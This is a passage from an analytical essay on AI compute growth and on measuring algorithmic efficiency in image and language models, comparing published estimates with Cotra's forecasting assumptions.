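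If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5 times per year to about 3.6 times. Developers can make up the difference only by expanding their clusters faster or by training across several clusters at once.

### Chips, data centres and company budgets

As companies disclose less about individual training runs, Epoch AI has turned to tracking hardware and spending. Its *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. When the database appeared in January 2026, the total was more than 15 million H100 equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most of the estimates have a 90% interval spanning about a factor of two. They are best for Nvidia,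 which has disclosed shipments of its recent chips, and worst for Amazon.

By these estimates, world spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Chips are only part of the cost of an AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion per year to run, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it.

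Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times per year. The compute of a run that used the whole of the largest site for a fixed number of days could therefore grow at the same rate. Construction has so far nearly kept pace with the compute trend, which is 3.6 times per year once growth in run length is excluded.

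Company budgets, the best available evidence, show no sign that spending has slowed since 2025 as Cotra expected. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is roughly quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is roughly tripling. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

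These budgets also pay for experiments and for running models for customers, and revenue from those customers may explain much of the growth. Nobody outside the companies knows how much goes to the largest training run. Cotra's figures imply that the largest run in 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion, so Anthropic would match her forecast by putting a seventh of its spending in one quarter into one model.

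Cotra forecast spending of $100 billion on a single training run in 2040, and set a ceiling of 1% of GDP, which is currently about $300 billion. Worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion per year, according to Epoch AI. Many companies share that sum, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Still, the total shows that investors will supply money on this scale before anyone has built a transformative model, which some of Cotra's readers had doubted.

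Cotra had reasoned partly from the cash that large technology companies held, which is now running short. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing, reserves or new investors. In August, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

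## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in image recognition

Algorithmic efficiency, the remaining factor in the crossing rule, is harder to measure than spending or prices because researchers usually report that a new model scores higher, not that it needs less compute to reach an old score. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this reduction in compute by holding performance fixed and counting the FLOP needed to reach it.

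### Retraining until each model matches AlexNet

Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The copy of AlexNet they trained had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how many passes over the training images each needed to match that score. The compute is

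training compute = 3 × FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

The factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. For AlexNet and for EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network of 2019, this gives

AlexNet: 3 × (0.77 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 3 × (0.39 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 4 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The ratio of these totals is 44. The paper's table gives them in the wrong unit, which would make them 86 times larger, but the error cancels in the ratio. The required compute therefore fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 15 months (Hernandez and Brown give 16). Efficiency rose 1.7-fold, or 0.23 orders of magnitude (OOM), per year. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same seven years.

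They compared 16 networks in all, but only six set a record for efficiency, and the trend describes those six:

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion FLOP per image (forward pass) | Reduction in compute since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 times |
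| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 times |

Some newer networks were less efficient by this measure. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

Small choices in training affected the measured gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown made the newer networks' learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, fall smoothly instead of in steps, which often improved measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The halving time is less sensitive to such choices than the gain is, because it depends on the gain's logarithm. A 30-fold gain over seven years gives a halving time of 17 months, and an 11-fold gain gives 24.

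The same method showed faster progress in other areas. In translation, the transformer matched Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier, with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every six months. In Go, efficiency rose eightfold in about a year, and in the video game Dota 2 it rose fivefold in two months, but each of those gains came from a single research group over a short period.

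When Hernandez and Brown announced the result in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, they promised to track efficiency records publicly. An outside index checked OpenAI's repository for these records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), in January 2025 and found no updates after June 2020.

### How Cotra used the result

Cotra relied mainly on the 16-month figure, but she also cited Hernandez and Brown's finding that the time to solve a set of mixed integer programming problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. That finding adds little independent support, because it extends a series from Grace's 2013 survey and because the chief executive of a company that sells software for solving such problems designed the benchmark.

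Cotra then chose slower rates for her model. The requirement halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten reprints her reasons, which vary in strength.

She argued that both sets of results came from narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. ImageNet was such a benchmark, but researchers were competing to reach the highest final accuracy, not to match AlexNet with the least compute. Hernandez and Brown point out that only AlexNet had been heavily tuned for that level of accuracy, so some of the 44-fold gain was a by-product of other work. Her argument still partly holds because the designers of MobileNet and ShuffleNet were deliberately looking for networks that needed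 little compute to run.

Cotra's best reason in 2020 for assuming slower progress was that researchers could reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model only indirectly, through work on other models. Still, Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the gain to techniques that are not specific to images, such as normalising the signals between layers and adding connections that skip layers. They accepted that these techniques might help much less on other tasks, including some kinds of reasoning. This uncertainty justifies considering a wide range of rates of progress more than it justifies assuming a slow one.

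Cotra's remaining reason was that progress might be needed on several separate problems. If the compute needed for each one halves every 16 months, the total does too, so progress slows only if some problems lag behind. Suppose two problems each take half the compute at first, and the requirement halves every 16 months for one and every 48 months for the other. After eight years, the first requirement has fallen 64-fold and the second fourfold, but the total has fallen only 7.5-fold, equivalent to halving every 33 months. Cotra's range is therefore plausible if progress is very uneven, but she gave no evidence that it was.

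Hernandez and Brown gave reasons to adjust in the other direction. Their method measures progress only after a capability exists, so it misses the advances that first made the capability feasible. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing system to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did. Cotra treated such breakthroughs separately from steady progress. But the faster gains in translation were steady progress by her definition, and they came from the kind of network that developers now use for language models.

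Her ceilings were also restrictive. She allowed the medium-horizon anchor a total improvement of about 3 orders of magnitude by 2100, while image classifiers had gained 1.6 orders of magnitude in seven years.

Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra's choice of source because no other study of algorithmic progress existed. This defence is fair, except that it overlooks Grace's survey, but it does not address Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time.

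### A statistical model of many classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate without retraining any models. They collected the published accuracy, training compute and dataset size of more than a hundred ImageNet models and asked how much better a model of a given size tended to be if it came out a year later.

They based their statistical model on scaling laws, formulas that describe how a network's error falls as its compute and data increase. Leaving out random variation, it is

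accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C represents effective compute and D effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the two curves are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low, however much there is of the other. The year terms represent better algorithms, which can reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, the data needed, or both.

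The rate of progress comes from comparing two coefficients. A year of better algorithms raises C by α_year, and doubling compute raises it by α_compute × ln 2. Algorithms are therefore worth a doubling of compute every

ln 2 × α_compute / α_year = 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

The estimated doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is about eight months. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to random resamples of the data. The doubling time averaged 8.95 months across the resamples, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5 per year, with an interval of 1.4 to 10.

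This interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and, barely, the two years that Cotra used for three of her anchors. It excludes her slower values. So the study is evidence that she was too cautious, but on its own it is not strong evidence against a two-year halving time.

The interval is wide because the effects of time, compute and training data are hard to separate in the dataset. Several quite different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to add mild assumptions about their likely size to rule out unrealistic ones. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to test whether it had changed.

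### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement between two models came from algorithms, compute and data. The answer depends on the order in which one changes the inputs. Extra compute may add many points of accuracy to an old algorithm but few to a new one that is already close to the maximum. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to average each input's contribution over all six possible orders.

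| Comparison | Fall in error (percentage points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 13.8 | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 6.6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms account for about 11.5 of the 27.6 points gained from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later network. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when developers kept training on the same images, and compute and data mattered more later. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises the shares as roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

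More than three-quarters of the algorithmic share came from using compute better rather than data, and this is the kind of gain the anchors model counts. The model's input should be the rate of algorithmic progress rather than the shares, because the shares depend on how fast developers increased compute.

### The fixed-threshold problem

Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the older method underestimates progress because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. An early network can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute, so a better algorithm saves little compute. To reach an accuracy close to the current record, an early network might need an enormous amount of compute, or might never reach it.

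Suppose, for example, that an old algorithm and a new one both reach 40% error with 10¹⁷ FLOP. The old algorithm's error halves with every 100-fold increase in compute, and the new one's halves with every tenfold increase.

| Target error | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP | none |
| 20% | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 times |
| 10% | 10²¹ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 100 times |

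The same invention saves no compute at the easy target but reduces the compute needed to reach the hard one by a factor of 100. Hard targets matter more for forecasting transformative AI, because a transformative model would be beyond anything that existing algorithms can reach with little compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only a network's single best guess:

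| Accuracy required | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

Nearly all of the variation comes from the last row. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean a gain of roughly 250,000-fold per year, which is not a sound basis for extrapolation. The short halving time mostly reflects how hard it was for earlier networks to reach 88% at all.

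The table also undermines the claim that the easy target explains why Hernandez and Brown found 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu found nine. AlexNet's accuracy on this measure is about 63%. (One passage of the paper gives 36.7%, which is the error rate and makes the target look much easier than it was.) Near that level, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is under eight months. Hernandez and Brown also tried the harder target of ResNet-50's accuracy and found 17 months, close to their first result, so most of the gap must come from something else.

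Erdil and Besiroglu suggested that Hernandez and Brown's retrained networks benefited from modern software libraries, which would make old algorithms look better than they were. But a faster library mainly lets a chip perform more operations per second, and both studies counted operations. The choice of networks may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained copies of old networks and any network designed with the help of a computer search, criteria that would exclude EfficientNet. Their interval is also wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

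Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress the main reason her forecast was too late, and it blames the underestimate on the easy target. Her own adjustment, lengthening the 16-month figure to two years, also contributed. Erdil and Besiroglu's central rate is 0.40 OOM per year, compared with 0.15 for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Starting with the 16-month figure accounts for about 70% of the difference, and her adjustment for the other 30%.

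### From images to language

ImageNet was useful for developing these methods because researchers had tested many networks on the same images for a decade, but it is a weaker basis for estimating a general rate of progress. The translation result suggested that progress in language could be more than twice as fast. ImageNet scores also cannot exceed 100%, so further gains become hard to measure as the best networks approach that limit. Language models learn from far larger and less uniform collections of data, so choosing or cleaning the data better can count as a gain in efficiency, whereas a fixed set of images rules out such improvements.

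Forecasters used the image results anyway while they had little other data. Epoch AI took 0.4 OOM per year from Erdil and Besiroglu as the baseline for its Direct Approach model. That choice has held up fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models with halving times of six to eight months, slightly shorter than the image figure and well inside its interval. However, measuring progress against fixed targets still produces very different results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares recent language models at fixed capability levels and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two to three months.

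## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate for language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu had found for images. Both studies fitted a statistical model to published results. The language model estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

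### The models and the test texts

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ho and colleagues collected perplexities from about 200 papers for three long-established test sets. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank consists mostly of newspaper text. They also tested 25 models themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data needed for the analysis. They used at most three models from any one paper so that papers reporting many similar models would not dominate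 the result.

Using old test texts made it possible to compare the small recurrent networks of 2012 with models like GPT-3. But there were few results from before 2017, and papers differed in how they split text into tokens and how much preceding text they gave the model. Adding a term for vocabulary size changed the estimate only slightly, to 8.0 months.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

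The statistical model starts from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

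To include better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow every year:

N_eff = N × e^((α_year / α) × (year − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^((β_year / β) × (year − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. The constants α_year and β_year set how fast this advantage grows, and the doubling times follow from them:

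T_N = ln 2 × α / α_year

T_D = ln 2 × β / β_year

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two growth rates:

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

The fitted values are α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, which give

T_N = 0.693 × 0.068 / 0.004 ≈ 11.8 years

T_D = 0.693 × 0.040 / 0.036 ≈ 0.77 years

T_C = 1 / (1/11.8 + 1/0.77) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

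Ho and colleagues refitted the model to random resamples of the data and got a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract rounds these figures to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. When effective compute doubles, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves, so the doubling time is also the halving time for the compute needed.

The calculation's split of progress between data and parameters is unreliable. It attributes nearly all the progress to better use of data and almost none to better use of parameters, but neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero on its own. Their combined effect is much better determined, because when one is high in a resample, the other tends to be low. Anson Ho later wrote in a review for Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain to parameters, while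 the overall rate stayed more stable.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in loss. In the fitted model, loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute, so doubling compute lowers it by about 3.4%. If papers had gradually adopted evaluation methods that lowered reported losses by that much, the change would appear in the model as a doubling of efficiency. Ho and colleagues thought this could explain only a small part of the trend, because a year of progress reduces perplexity by around 10%.

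### Choosing among 90 specifications

The researchers had to decide, for example, whether the exponents should differ between test texts and whether to treat better algorithms as improving the use of parameters, data or both. They compared about 90 specifications by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting to the rest and checking how well the fit predicted the omitted model's result.

In the preferred version, A and B differ between test texts but the exponents and the rate of progress do not. This version explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted very slightly better but had two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each text. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions in which the exponents changed over time did nearly as well, so the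 data are not enough to establish that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

As a simpler check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of a well-known older one with less compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2's perplexity halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These halving times roughly agree with the main result, but they vary considerably with the perplexity level chosen.

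"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found little evidence that progress had sped up. The halving time was much shorter after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small when the data were split at other years. Compared with other designs, the transformer, introduced in 2017, gave a gain equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of average progress.

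### How much came from compute

Compute contributed more to the improvement in language models than algorithms did. Extrapolating the measured rate of algorithmic progress over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, training compute therefore accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute.

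The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because nobody trained a very large model with 2014 methods.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to split the improvement from one model to another into separate contributions, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image models. In the table, "scaling" means more parameters and more data.

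| Comparison | Scaling | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM, an improved recurrent network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs, scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement. The share from algorithms shrank over time, although the rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after the transformer arrived. The more likely reason is that developers began to increase compute faster.

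### Later corrections

The estimated halving times changed in the final version, which Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. The preferred specification now gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Combining specifications gave 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract still gives about 8 months, but its interval widened from 5 to 14 months to 2 to 22 months. The researchers doubted the shortest halving times in these intervals but published them for transparency.

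Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed the results little, according to Ho's review for Epoch AI. The review keeps the central estimate of 3 times per year but uses updated data to give a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times, or a halving time of 2 to 20 months. Whitfill also raised a more serious objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025): the method is biased if developers with better algorithms choose to train with different amounts of compute.

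People who cite the paper for "8 months, between 5 and 14" are therefore using an interval that has since been widened considerably. The lower end of the wider interval, 1.5 times per year, matters most for checking Cotra's assumption because it is only slightly faster than the 1.41 times per year she assumed for the medium-horizon anchor.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to how well a model writes software or solves mathematical problems. Benchmarks measure such abilities more directly, but most stop distinguishing the best models within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collaborated on the project, and Google DeepMind paid for it.

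They assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 used in the image study. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, two models can be compared even if they have none in common. The units are arbitrary, and zero is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units per year.

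To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, Ho, Denain and colleagues related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data at different scales, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average was k = 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and found that it rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

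e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The paper rounds this to 6 times per year, a halving time of about 4.7 months.

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate of progress. The LLaMA 2 models give k = 0.20 and progress of 4 times per year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and 20 times per year. The range widens to 1 to 50 times per year when the uncertainty within each generation is included. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

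They also tried other methods on the same data:

- Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7 times per year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms.
- Fitting capability to compute and release date together gives 20 times per year. Here too, it is hard to separate two causes that rose together.
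- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9 times per year.
- Grouping models of similar capability and measuring how the lowest compute in each group fell gives a median of 10 times per year, but the groups range from 2 to 400 times.

The spread of these results is more informative than any one of them. A forecaster could use the same scores and estimates of compute to defend a halving time of either eight months or three months.

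The newer study's main result is about twice the 2024 rate, but the two studies measure slightly different things. Benchmark scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining, whereas public estimates of compute cover mostly pretraining. The newer study therefore includes some gains from post-training without counting all of the compute behind them.

Epoch AI now maintains the scale, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model to improve its uncertainty estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

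### Catching up with an existing model

Aaron Scher of MIRI asked more narrowly how quickly the training compute needed to match a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, using only those labelled "confident" or "likely". For each of a dozen scores, from 5 to 60 points, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them.

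The median rate across these scores was 16 times per year, a halving time of three months. An average weighted toward the scores with better data was 57 times per year, which Scher rounded to 60 for the title. The individual rates ranged from 2 to 30,000 times per year, and each came from a line through only two to eight models.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier, despite using about an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 47-fold per year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and generated about seven times as many tokens on the tests. Scher estimated that running the tests on it cost roughly ten times as much, which offsets part of the saving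 in training.

One critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so almost any later model of similar ability would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. The critic expected the method to match earlier estimates once those two models were excluded.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times per year, and the median stayed at 16. Rates were also high, at 16 to 26 times per year, for scores between 30 and 40, where neither model had set the trend. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but preferred the median and noted that removing two models had still moved the average noticeably.

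Their remaining disagreement was smaller. The critic thought the method overstated progress because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models shift compute from training to use. Scher accepted the first point but was less worried about the second, since the compute used for any one task is usually small. Both thought 3 times per year was too low an estimate for catching up. Scher's central forecast was that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take 20 times less compute, while the critic's was about 13 times less. Scher's overall estimate for catching up was 20 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

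Missing compute estimates may also exaggerate the trend. OpenAI's o1, for example, could have reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, but it is absent, so the series may start from a model that used more compute than the first one to reach that level. Weak early models are missing too, so GPT-4 is the starting point for every score up to 20.

Even a correct estimate of the catch-up rate would be the wrong input for the anchors model. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's output, and they know that their goal is achievable. The developer of the first transformative model would have neither advantage. Scher distinguished catching up from advancing the frontier and claimed to have measured only catching up. The result is more useful for estimating how quickly a capability will spread to developers with less compute.

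### What falling prices imply

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied the cost of using models, which avoided the problem of undisclosed training compute. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying tokens by price gave the cost of running the benchmark, including the cost of long reasoning, which the price per token alone doesn't reflect. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell.

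For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 per year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of about 12 per year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Prices also fall because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that sellers have little room for high margins. Their costs fell 4.6 times per year on the science questions and 4.7 times on the mathematics problems. The researchers then divided by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware:

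science questions: 4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2 times per year

mathematics problems: 4.7 / 1.43 ≈ 3.3 times per year

These correspond to halving times of about seven months. The choice of hardware figure makes little difference, since both results would be about 3.1 with the 1.49 times per year that Epoch AI estimated from chip sales.

The selection of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, they estimated that efficiency changed by a factor of 1.9 per year for mathematics and 0.85 for science, where it would have got slightly worse. They had good reason to focus on the best-value models, since others may be designed for speed or for different tasks, but the estimate from those models doesn't describe the market as a whole.

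The study also measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train one, and one can fall while the other rises. For example, a small model trained on far more text than usual takes little compute to run but more compute to train than is typical for its size. The price-based estimate is therefore weak support for a training rate of 3 times per year, even though the numbers match.

### The estimates side by side

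The table includes two further estimates. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports about 1.6 times per year when data and model size stay the same. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho gave a personal best guess of 10 times per year after accounting for all training compute, including post-training. Intervals are in times per year, and some of the rates and halving times are conversions.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Halving time |
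|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | scaling law fitted to loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, final version | same, specifications combined | 2012–2023 | 3.0 times | 1.4 to 130 (95%) | 7.5 months |
| Same study, updated data | same | – | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 7.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | capability scale, k from LLaMA models | 2023–2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 (range) | 4.7 months |
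| Same study | k from all models | 2023–2025 | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) | 8.4 months |
| Same study | compute and date fitted together | 2023–2025 | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) | 2.8 months |
| Same study | lowest compute at similar capability | 2023–2025 | 10 times | 2 to 400 (range) | 3.6 months |
| Scher, MIRI, median | lowest compute at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 (range) | 3.0 months |
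| Scher, weighted average | same | 2023–2025 | 57 times | same | 2.1 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 7.1 months |
| Same study, mathematics | same | 2024–2025 | 3.3 times | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%) | 7.0 months |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | data and model size held fixed | – | 1.6 times | – | 18 months |
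| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | judgement | – | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months |
| **Cotra's assumption** | **judgement** | **from 2025** | **1.22 to 1.41 times** | **–** | **24 to 42 months** |

Every central estimate is faster than Cotra's, and few of the intervals include even her fastest rate. The estimates are not independent, because Ho worked on several of them and both Scher and the Rosetta Stone study used compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Still, a two-year halving time would fairly describe progress in language models only if all the estimates were too fast.

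For the crossing rule, 3 times per year is the safest of these figures. It comes from the study that measured training compute against a fixed standard over the longest period, and it leaves out most of what makes catching up easier. This is 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, about three times Cotra's 0.15 for the medium-horizon anchor. At that rate, efficiency would have improved by 3 OOM between 2020 and the middle of 2026, about as much as she allowed for that anchor by 2100. None of these studies tests her view that broad abilities improve more slowly than benchmark scores.

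## Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Central estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from 1.6 to 57 times per year. Small datasets explain part of the spread, but most of the estimates also assume that methods are equally good across developers and equally useful at every scale, and they count better training data as better algorithms. If these assumptions are wrong, as they may be, even a precise measurement of past progress could be the wrong input for Cotra's model.

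### Differences between developers

Ho and colleagues assume in their scaling-law study that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so they treat a university's 2023 model as having methods as good as a leading company's from that year. Whitfill objected that quality varies within a year, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

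A simplified version of the scaling law, with data as the only input, shows the problem:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × year − β × ε

L is again the loss and D is again the number of training tokens, and ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the norm for that year. Researchers cannot observe ε, so they fit the equation without it and report β_year / β as the rate of progress.

If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the rate comes out too high. Either is plausible, because a well-run company may be good at both collecting data and designing algorithms, or may use its better algorithms to beat its rivals with less data.

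Whitfill simulated the error using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, with true progress set at 45% per year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods reduced the measured rate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much methods vary between developers.

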